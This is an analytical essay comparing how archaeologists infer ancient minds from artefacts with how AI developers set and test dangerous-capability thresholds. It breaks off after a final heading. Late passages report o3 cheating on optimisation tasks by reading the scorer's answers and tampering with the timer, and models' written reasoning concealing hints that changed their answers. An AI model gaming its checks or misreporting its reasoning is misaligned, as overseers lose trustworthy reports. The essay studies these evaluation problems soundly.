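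The battery also reflects the language and culture of a particular group of people. Its examples are in English, and 3 of the 100 points are for English usage. Sample questions cover the Congress of Vienna and contrapposto, a pose in ancient Greek sculpture. A professor in Beijing who knew no English would lose points for reasons unrelated to general intelligence, just as the first Australians would have done badly on a checklist drawn up in Europe. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adapting the tests to other languages and cultures.

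Even after translation, the tests would still be based on human cognition. The Google DeepMind researchers think that some parts of human cognition probably do not matter for AI, and that AI systems probably have useful processes that people lack. A system with what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call "strange intelligence" could therefore fail a battery of human tests for years while transforming the economy.

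Human-derived tests avoid the circularity of the archaeologists' symbolism test, because nobody assumes in advance that only humans can pass them. They are centred on humans, but people are the right comparison if the question is whether AI can replace human workers. A hospital considering replacing a pharmacist with an AI system needs to know whether the system can do what the pharmacist does, and it gains little from knowing that the system also has abilities no pharmacist ever had.

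I think this reply justifies comparing AI with people, but not weighting ten mental abilities equally.

Weak visual perception would matter a lot in a radiologist's job and hardly at all in a translator's, so the weight given to each ability should depend on the job. *A Definition of AGI* does not claim to predict automation. It has a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Employers can also reorganise a job around a system's weaknesses, so AI might replace much of a profession without matching the abilities of any one member.

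Other definitions are based on consequences rather than abilities. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered treating AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. An accountant could check that, whereas nobody has a comparable way to check for "human level". But Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent, and profit also depends on prices, competition and the cost of computing.

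### Who declared AGI in 2026, and on what grounds?

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has twice declared that AGI has been achieved. He first did so in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast, and according to TechSpot (2026) he based the claim on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) noted that AGI has no universally accepted definition. On 6 September, Huang announced that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a model trained on chips that Nvidia sells, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. His first declaration relied on an effect of the technology, its popularity, while the second relied on a gain in capability.

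Brockman was more careful. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He told Stratechery that OpenAI had once expected a moment everyone would recognise, but AGI had turned out to be "this almost blurry thing". He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. This is a sensible description of what happens when people hold different thresholds and a technology improves quickly, but it is almost impossible to prove wrong because Brockman named no test that Astra could have failed.

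AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, test or standard of evidence. It compares Astra with many proposed tests, starting with Alan Turing's imitation game, and finds that none is generally accepted. It also cautions against crediting Astra with the proof that OpenAI put forward for the Navier–Stokes problem, because a stronger internal model produced the proof and OpenAI used Astra only to formalise and check it. An archaeologist would make a similar mistake by treating beads from one site and bone tools from another as evidence of one group's modern behaviour.

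The best evidence for Astra's generality came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals players have to work out for themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize measured efficiency by counting the actions a player needed, and had tested about 500 members of the public. In its most efficient set-up, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to remain a dividing line between people and AI.

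Astra's score depended on the software around it. It scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 per cent when OpenAI's own tools preserved its earlier reasoning. This 37-point difference raises the same question about memory that divides Brockman and Hendrycks.

ARC Prize did not call Astra an AGI. It had said at the test's launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and the games are much simpler and more predictable than the real world. No finite test could confirm that a system can learn *any* human skill. ARC Prize looks for a remaining gap between people and AI, and builds a harder benchmark when AI closes the previous one. If it continues this way, AGI will arrive when designers can no longer find anything that people learn more efficiently than machines, so the date will depend partly on how inventive the designers are.

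The research firm Forrester had at least written down its criteria beforehand, defining AGI in August 2025 as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* concludes that Astra has reached the first of four stages. Astra built its own tools and learned during the ARC games, but it lost what it had learned at the end of each run. Forrester calls collaboration "the thin leg" because models can clarify a user's goals, but not reliably.

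Forrester accuses other experts of moving the goalposts from AGI to superintelligence. Its main example is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had dismissed Huang's claim as having "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, but his reply to Huang instead used ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage had proposed, with success on at least eight counting as strong evidence of generality. This is another rule for combining abilities, and it allows failure on any two tasks, however serious.

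Forrester's definition of AGI requires a system to act across domains, but its first stage requires only that the system work effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. Someone who applied the definition strictly could accept everything Forrester reports about Astra and still conclude that AGI had not arrived.

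## How do dangerous capability thresholds work?

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says that the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI therefore paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Jensen Huang made a broader judgement a month later, when he declared that Astra was an AGI, but his declaration did not require anyone to act.

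A capability threshold usually covers one kind of harm, so evaluators can ignore most of a model's strengths and weaknesses. They still have to work out how the results of tests they can run now relate to a disaster that has not happened.

### From a threat to a safeguard

Developers usually make the connection in seven steps. In the case of biological weapons, they run roughly as follows.

1. The developer describes a threat scenario, such as a person with some scientific training but no specialist skill who wants to make a known weapon.
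2. The developer asks what stops that person today and which AI ability would remove the obstacle. The usual worry is that a model could replace expert advice.
3. The developer puts that ability into words. This is the threshold.
4. Evaluators choose proxy tasks, because nobody can safely test the real thing. They may ask the model science questions, have specialists examine its advice, or compare people who use the model with people who have only the internet.
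5. The developer sets an early-warning level below the threshold, to leave time for preparing safeguards.
6. Somebody weighs the results and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold.
7. If it has, or might have, the developer puts particular safeguards in place before releasing the model, and sometimes before using it internally.

The wording at the third step leaves a lot to the judgement at the sixth. Anthropic has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, and another for novel ones, CB-2. According to the definition quoted in *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Two evaluators could agree on every test result but disagree about whether the help was significant.

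These thresholds are about help because a model can raise the risk without being able to do anything catastrophic alone. In the simplest case,

expected attacks per year = people who try × chance that each succeeds.

Suppose 200 people attempt an attack each year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success (these figures are invented). That gives 0.02 successful attacks a year, or one every 50 years. A model that tripled everyone's chances would raise the rate to 0.06, or one every 17 years. Safeguards that blocked 90% of the extra help would lower it to 0.024, or one every 42 years. A model can therefore be over a threshold while the remaining risk is fairly small. For example, Anthropic thought Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, but said it posed a "very low but not negligible" catastrophic risk with safeguards in place.

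An early-warning level works only if the developer can estimate how far a model is from the threshold. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer. It could not predict a buffer confidently with its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough predictions.

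At the same time, Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed testing. That was a reasonable motive, but a longer interval requires a larger buffer. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task a model can complete grows about 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six.

### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

Evaluators rule a capability in when they have good evidence that a model has it, and rule it out when they have good evidence that it does not. These judgments need different tests. An easy proxy task is useful for ruling a capability out, because a model that fails it would presumably fail the real task too, but passing it is much weaker evidence that the model has the capability. A realistic task is better for ruling a capability in, but a model may fail one simply because the evaluators did not bring out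 its best performance.

As models improve, they begin to pass the easy tests before anyone has shown that they have the dangerous capability. During that period, which may be long, evaluators can only report that they cannot rule the capability out.

Ruling out also takes a lot of evidence if a low success rate would be dangerous. Suppose a model fails all of n independent attempts at a task. At 95 per cent confidence, its true success rate could still be as high as

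1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3/n. After 30 failures in a row, the model might still succeed almost 10 per cent of the time. It would take about 300 failures to get the limit down to 1 per cent, and that assumes that the tasks resemble the real one and that the model was doing its best.

The consequence of an inconclusive test therefore depends on whether the developer must show that a model has crossed a threshold or that it hasn't. gentic.news argues that the gap between what evaluators can measure and what a threshold describes creates a bias towards "not crossed". This is right if a developer acts only on proof that a model has crossed the threshold, because a model with inconclusive results is then treated as below it. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025, however, Anthropic could release a model under its ordinary safeguards only if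 it could show that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise it had to apply the stronger safeguards and check that the model did not need even stronger ones.

### The decision about Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first had to use this rule when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Its policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. All its earlier models had been at ASL-2. A model reached the ASL-3 threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This threshold was close to what later became CB-1.

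Anthropic had been able to rule this out for earlier models, but Claude Opus 4 showed more knowledge of the relevant science and did better on the tests. In one trial, Anthropic asked people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, those who had only the internet scored about 25 per cent on average, and those who also had a version of Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored about 63 per cent. A good written plan is still far from a working weapon, so the trial could not show that the model had the dangerous capability. But the difference in scores made it hard to conclude that the model gave no significant help.

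Anthropic announced that it could no longer clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It had not concluded that the model had done so, but it applied ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution while it continued to study the question. It did rule out the need for ASL-4, the next level. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released on the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

Some of the safeguards were meant to stop people from getting dangerous help from the model. Under plans Anthropic had described in October 2024, software called classifiers would check requests and answers as they were produced, other systems would look for suspicious use afterwards, and staff would respond quickly when someone found a way around the protections. The other safeguards were meant to stop people from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because a thief could run a copy without any classifiers.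 These included requiring more than one person to authorise access to the weights and limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them.

The case for acting before the question is settled is that a missed danger could do much more harm than unnecessary safeguards. If it would do 100 times as much, and the safeguards would prevent that harm, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 per cent. But classifiers sometimes block legitimate scientists. Precaution also makes it less urgent to find out whether a model has crossed the threshold, and a developer that never finds out will learn little about how good its tests are.

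Eight days before the release, Anthropic had made the ASL-3 security standard slightly easier to meet. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it had to stop. The revised version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision. It changed the required safeguards rather than the threshold, but a stated level of protection means less if the developer can change it just before having to provide it.

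From May 2025 until April 2026, the safeguard classifiers were also not running on some of Anthropic's traffic, and nobody at the company noticed for most of a year. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as the most serious disclosure in the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic retroactively worsened its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons as a result. The judgement about Claude Opus 4 may have been sound, but the final step, applying the safeguards, still failed for some traffic.

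### How the three main frameworks differ

Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind. By the time GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, published its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies had followed. The frameworks share a basic structure but differ in how much they require. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an earlier comparison of 12 of the frameworks, found that eight described conditions for halting development and only seven covered elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance in a test.

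OpenAI still uses version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds for each. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" as one that could open unprecedented routes. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Astra's predecessors, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

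Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels. It runs "early-warning evaluations" to look for signs that a model is approaching one of these levels, and applies some safeguards before the model reaches it (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger a smaller assessment and a proportionate response when a risk is significant but not yet critical (*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). The update also raised the security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-funded non-state groups.

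OpenAI had moved in the opposite direction a year earlier by dropping its "Low" and "Medium" levels. Every useful model was at least Medium by then, so neither level affected a decision. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that the lower levels were still useful because they showed outsiders where a model stood on a scale of danger. That seems a good reason for having them, since a framework with only High and Critical gives little sign of whether a model has just passed High or is about to reach Critical.

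Anthropic changed its framework the most. Its original policy required particular safeguards at each capability level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, was a complete rewrite. It was built around a public roadmap of safety goals and regular public reports that assess the risk from all the company's deployed models together. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has the ASLs in an appendix. GovAI thought it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. It added that the effect would depend on how Anthropic and its competitors behaved.

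The table lists the main changes to thresholds and the main occasions when a developer reported being close to one.

| Date | Developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Split its threshold for AI research in two, and added one for help to state weapons programmes |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Dropped two of its four levels and moved persuasion out of the framework |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Applied ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out the threshold |
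| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Sharpened the definitions of its critical levels |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Rewrote its policy around risk reports |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Clarified its threshold for AI research |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Added tracked levels below the critical ones |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Revised its threshold for novel weapons |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra |
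| November 2026 | Anthropic | Told investors that it "may imminently meet" its AI research threshold |

Some of these revisions corrected faults. Anthropic's AI research threshold, for instance, had referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities were advancing twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it had meant the pace of AI capabilities.

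Doubling the speed of progress is probably harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because progress also depends on computing power. Suppose the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of research labour multiplied by the square root of computing power. Doubling researchers' productivity alone would then speed up progress by only 41 per cent, and doubling the speed would take a fourfold increase in productivity. Anthropic said the clarification did not significantly change the policy, but outsiders had been reading the threshold in two ways that could have put the crossing at quite different dates.

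Mellars had a similar difficulty when he changed the weights on his list of modern traits after seeing the African evidence. The people with the most relevant knowledge often already know how the candidates have performed. Unlike Mellars, developers also have a commercial interest in the answer.

### Computing power as a threshold

The European Union's AI Act instead uses training compute as a marker. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

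A common estimate of the computing power needed to train a language model is

C = 6ND,

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations and fall just below the line. With 17 trillion tokens, it would be just above.

The two models would be almost equally dangerous. The advantage of using training compute as the measure is that developers know the figure roughly before training begins and can calculate it without testing the finished model. A model also cannot lower the figure by deliberately doing badly on a test.

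Brain size is a comparable marker in human evolution, since researchers can measure a skull without knowing how its owner behaved. It would not have separated Neanderthals from *Homo sapiens*, and it cannot explain why people with similar brains lived so differently. Computing power has the same limitations. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same number of operations, and tools can make a model more capable after training. A fixed compute threshold will therefore let through increasingly capable models. It also cannot distinguish a model trained on a lot of biology from one whose developer removed that material from the training data.

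Legislators use computing power mainly to decide which developers must look for dangers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher than the EU's. Developers above these thresholds need their own framework for judging the dangers. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework, based on its *Preparedness Framework*, that explains how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU's code of practice. Although the legal threshold is precise, a developer's obligations after crossing it still depend on the vaguer thresholds in its own documents.

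### When the tests run out

Evaluators call a test saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so that it can no longer show differences between them. If a model passes all 20 of the hardest tasks in a saturated test, evaluators can be fairly confident that it would pass at least 86 per cent of similar tasks, but they can't rule out a higher level of ability, because the test has no harder tasks.

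METR's measurements of Claude Opus 4.6 show what happens near that point. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few very long tasks, and had often guessed how long people would need for them instead of timing anyone. In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon of any model would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March she already considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

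METR responded by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found in November that public models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks. This makes measurement harder, because those people's results no longer provide an upper reference point. The models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models still fell short on open-ended ones.

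Open-ended tests may stay informative for longer, but scoring them takes judgement, so people can disagree about the results. Longer tests with checkable answers avoid this problem but cost more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new tasks that would each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists do every task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, before counting the work of designing the tasks. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a test with a ceiling four times the best model's current horizon will last a little over seven months.

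Saturation has most clearly affected Anthropic's thresholds for AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the two, which is the ability to automate the work of an entry-level researcher. But it admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like, including a survey about how people were using the model.

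METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It criticised the section's survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed without that evidence.

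By the autumn the threshold had changed, and the evidence was harder to interpret. Cotra (2026) summarises the July wording in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is crossed only if Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI doing the research rather than to extra computing power. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. In a filing for investors that week, Anthropic expected to cross it in the near future.

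The findings leave room for both views. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate of the pace of progress as roughly double the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. A threshold of two lies near the middle of that range, so the estimate doesn't settle whether the threshold has been met. The range also leaves out the uncertainty created by the problem of scale that Lewis described. If time horizons doubled at a constant pace, someone counting hours instead of doublings would find progress twice as fast after a single doubling.

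Outsiders cannot examine much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors, though METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, in which case the warning came after the models were in use.

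Measuring capability also matters for risks that have no simple threshold, such as misalignment. The August report raised Anthropic's rating of that risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its case with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and it lists among the case's limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

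In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's verdict on this case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

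A safety argument that relies on a model's limited abilities has to be made again for each more capable model. It also depends on tests that can still find those limits, and METR reported a month later that such tests were getting harder to build.

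## If a marker is present, what does it prove?

An artefact proves that its maker could make it, just as a passed test proves that a model could pass it. Archaeologists and AI evaluators usually also want to know which abilities the result required, and they can get this badly wrong if there was an easier way to produce the result than the one they had in mind.

### The least a maker must have had

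In *From Things to Thinking*, Currie and Killin call this reasoning "minimal-capacity inference". An archaeologist works out the minimum mental capacity needed to make an object and infers that its maker had at least that much. Killin and Pain, in *How WEIRD is Cognitive Archaeology?*, describe it as fairly common in reasoning about ancient minds.

A flute from Hohle Fels in south-western Germany was made from a vulture's wing bone about 40,000 years ago. It is nearly 22 centimetres long, and cut marks beside its five finger holes suggest the maker measured where to put them. Nobody makes an instrument like this at the first attempt, so there must already have been a tradition of making them. People must also have cared about music, or they would not have put so much skilled work into the flute.

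This gives only a lower limit, since the flute-maker may have had many abilities that the flute did not require. It also differs from an argument about what usually accompanies an object. Flute-makers of the same period sometimes used mammoth ivory, which they had to saw in half, hollow out and glue back together. These flutes were no better than bone ones and needed new glue after about half an hour of playing. Killin suggests that objects that took so much work were signs of social rank. That may be right, but people could make an ivory flute without having a social hierarchy.

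Researchers can agree about an object and still disagree about what making it required. Stone handaxes of the Acheulean tradition, which began about 1.7 million years ago, often have a symmetrical teardrop shape. Some archaeologists infer from this shape that the makers pictured the finished tool and planned ahead. Gary Tomlinson argues that they could have learned by trial and error and by copying one another's movements, and that the symmetry came from repeating the same gestures. If he is right, a handaxe is evidence of much less planning than it seems to be.

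Currie and Killin think the main difficulty is often weak theories about which abilities a task requires, rather than a shortage of remains. Some early work relied on Jean Piaget's theory of how children's minds develop and became less convincing when psychologists began to question his theory.

Even a sound inference of this kind does not show when an ability first appeared. The first people to make a flute may have had the same abilities as their great-grandparents. Pain's *What Can the Lithic Record Tell Us About the Evolution of Hominin Cognition?* distinguishes such inferences from "cognitive-transition inference", which treats a change in technology as a sign of a change in minds.

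### The case of Neanderthal glue

Neanderthals used tar made from birch bark to fix stone tools to handles. The oldest known pieces, from Campitello in Italy, are about 200,000 years old. Birch trees don't ooze this tar, so somebody has to make it by heating the bark. Archaeologists have interpreted that fact in three different ways.

Researchers first saw the tar as evidence of advanced planning. Two lumps had been found in 1963 in an open-cast mine at Königsaue in Germany, one of them with a fingerprint and the impression of a stone tool. Decades later, chemists identified them as birch tar. Modern chemists can make birch tar easily in airtight flasks with careful temperature control, but people using Stone Age materials had great difficulty. The researchers concluded that Neanderthals could not have discovered how to make it by accident. The Independent quotes their view that Neanderthals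 must have had technical and manual abilities "comparable to those of modern Homo sapiens".

The argument depended on how hard the process was, and experiments soon made it look easier. *Experimental methods for the Palaeolithic dry distillation of birch bark* (Kozowyk, Soressi and colleagues, 2017) tested three methods that needed no pottery.

| Method | What the researchers did | Best yield from 100 g of bark |
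|---|---|---|
| Ash mound | Covered a tight roll of bark with ash and embers | About 1 g |
| Pit roll | Put a roll of bark in a small pit, with embers on top and a bark cup below | 2.4 g |
| Raised structure | Put bark on a mesh above a pit, covered it with earth and lit a fire over it | 9.6 g |

Earlier researchers thought that tar-makers needed to keep the temperature between 340 and 370°C. Kozowyk and colleagues found in experiments that tar formed even when temperatures varied far more widely. They concluded that people could have developed the technology in small steps, starting with traces of tar on a half-burned roll of bark.

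In the experiments, the ash mound had the fewest parts but needed the most attention. Its user had to keep adjusting the ash and embers, and the most experienced person got the most consistent results. The raised structure was harder to build, but it kept the bark away from the flames, which made the temperature easier to manage. Calling a method "simple" can therefore mean that it has few parts or that it takes little skill, and one doesn't imply the other.

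The second interpretation came from a still easier method. In *Birch tar production does not prove Neanderthal behavioral complexity* (2019), Patrick Schmidt and colleagues reported that burning bark close to stones in a hearth leaves tar on the stones. The University of Tübingen's *One argument for Neanderthal genius debunked* (2019) describes how they burned fresh or dead bark near flat river stones and had a usable amount of tar after three hours. They used the tar to glue a stone scraper to a wooden handle, then scraped the tough membrane from a calf's thigh bone with the tool. The glue held and was stronger than tar from the more complex methods.

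Anyone with a fire, some birch bark and a smooth stone could have discovered this easy way of making tar by accident. Claudio Tennie, one of the researchers, suggested that Neanderthals might have rediscovered it several times without passing it on. Schmidt and colleagues showed only that the easy method existed, not that Neanderthals had used it, but that was enough to undermine the inference from tar to complex planning. If easy and complex methods both readily produce tar, finding another lump hardly changes the odds that Neanderthals used one rather than the other.

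### How did Neanderthals make the Königsaue tar?

For the third interpretation, Schmidt and another group of colleagues looked in the tar itself for traces of how it was made. *Production method of the Königsaue birch tar documents cumulative culture in Neanderthals* (2023) compares the two Königsaue lumps with 61 experimental tars that the researchers made by five methods, 31 in the open and 30 underground. They shone infrared light through samples of each tar to identify its chemical bonds, which absorb different wavelengths.

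Suberin, a tough substance in bark, gave the most useful signal. It was clearly present in the tars made underground, where liquid drips down from the bark, but very weak or absent in those made in the open. Both Königsaue lumps contained it. A second technique detected soot compounds in an experimental tar made in the open, but none in the lumps or in a tar made underground.

The researchers concluded that Neanderthals had made the tar underground, with little oxygen. The makers couldn't see or correct the process once it had started, so they probably had to follow a recipe. It seemed unlikely that anyone had invented such a method from scratch. The researchers therefore took the tar as evidence of cumulative culture, with Neanderthals improving on an easier method they already had.

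This made the tar a marker again, but mainly of how well Neanderthals learned from one another, whereas the original argument was about how well an individual Neanderthal could plan. The new argument would hold even if none of them understood why the recipe worked.

It also depends on the chemistry, which other researchers have disputed. Kozowyk, Baron and Langejans (2023), in *Identifying Palaeolithic birch tar production techniques*, tested chemical signs that archaeologists use to identify how people thousands of years later made tar in pottery. One of these, behenic acid, is supposed to indicate tar that dripped into a separate pot, but it also turned up in both of their samples of tar scraped from stones, so it can't reliably identify the older methods. Chasan (2024) was more optimistic, and tentatively identified two methods, including condensation on stones, from the chemistry of a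 larger collection of experimental tars.

*Suberin-related bands identified with FTIR are unreliable to differentiate Neanderthal tar production* (Kozowyk, Langejans and Poulis, 2025) then examined the suberin signal itself, using a related infrared technique on 87 experimental tars. On average, the tars differed much as Schmidt's team had reported. But more than ten of the 48 tars made in the open had a suberin signal at least as strong as that of some tars made underground. Reheating can also change part of the signal. The Königsaue lumps had lain among layers of peat, which can contain suberin from roots, but nobody has tested whether enough of it could get into the tar to affect the signal.

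As a rough calculation, suppose that all underground tars have the signal and that 11 in 48 open-air tars have it too. Finding the signal would then multiply the odds of an underground method by about 4.4, raising an even chance to about 81 per cent. That is useful evidence, but much weaker than the clean separation in the 2023 experiments suggested. The absence of soot compounds also suggests an underground method, but that comparison used only one experimental tar of each kind, and nobody knows how well the compounds survive for tens of thousands of years.

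The two sides agree on what would settle the matter. Schmidt and Tennie (2024), in *Problems with two recent Petri net analyses of Neanderthal adhesive technology*, write that tar finds are not enough on their own as evidence about minds and that researchers must investigate how Neanderthals made the tar. Evidence of how something was made can settle questions that the object alone cannot, but only if researchers have checked that each method leaves a distinctive trace.

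### What does a passed AI test show?

AI evaluators make a minimal-capacity inference when they say that a model must be able to reason because it solved a set of reasoning problems. The inference is only as good as the test's construct validity, the degree to which the test measures the ability it is said to measure.

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed this question by having 29 experts examine 445 papers from leading conferences that introduced or used language-model benchmarks. About half of the benchmarks were meant to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that were not clearly defined. Only 16 per cent of the studies used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. An earlier review, *BetterBench* by Anka Reuel and colleagues (2024), assessed 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices and also found that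 most did not report whether differences between models were statistically significant.

These reviews show that many benchmark designers had not done the work needed to tell whether the models had the abilities in question, not that the models lacked them. A designer who has not defined reasoning cannot say which ways of reaching the answer would count as reasoning, and so cannot tell when a model has used an easier method instead.

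The most familiar shortcut to a high benchmark score is memorisation. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote more than a thousand new arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school maths questions. Some families of models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and models that were better at reproducing GSM8K's text tended to drop further, so contamination had raised some scores. The leading models of the time hardly dropped at all, so it did not explain their high scores.

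*The SWE-Bench Illusion*, by Shanchao Liang and colleagues (2025), tested whether models had memorised SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software that a model has to repair. Liang and colleagues gave models the description of each fault without the code and asked which file contained it. The best result was 76 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for projects outside the benchmark. The second figure shows that descriptions often contain good clues, or that models have learned a lot about popular software. The gap suggests that models had also memorised some of the benchmark.

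A model can also use a shortcut, a pattern that usually leads to the right answer without requiring the ability being tested. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to arithmetic problems. In one, a man picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, yet some models subtracted the five small ones, apparently because a remark like that normally calls for subtraction. Later models are much better at mathematics, but it is still useful to change a detail that should make no difference and see whether the answer changes.

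Cheating is more worrying. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model, when asked to make a program run faster, had searched the scoring software for the correct answer, returned that answer and interfered with the timer. It cheated in about 30 per cent of runs on one set of research-engineering tasks, but in fewer than 1 per cent on a broader set. An evaluator who looked only at scores would have credited o3 with skill at optimising programs. METR found a different skill, perhaps more important for safety, by reading records of what the model did.

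AI evaluators can therefore investigate the process by writing new questions, removing information a task should require, or reading every command a model ran. But some records of the process are less reliable than they look, as the suberin signal was. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. So a model's own account of how it reached an answer is weaker evidence than a record of its actions or an experiment that changes the question.

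### From high scores to real help

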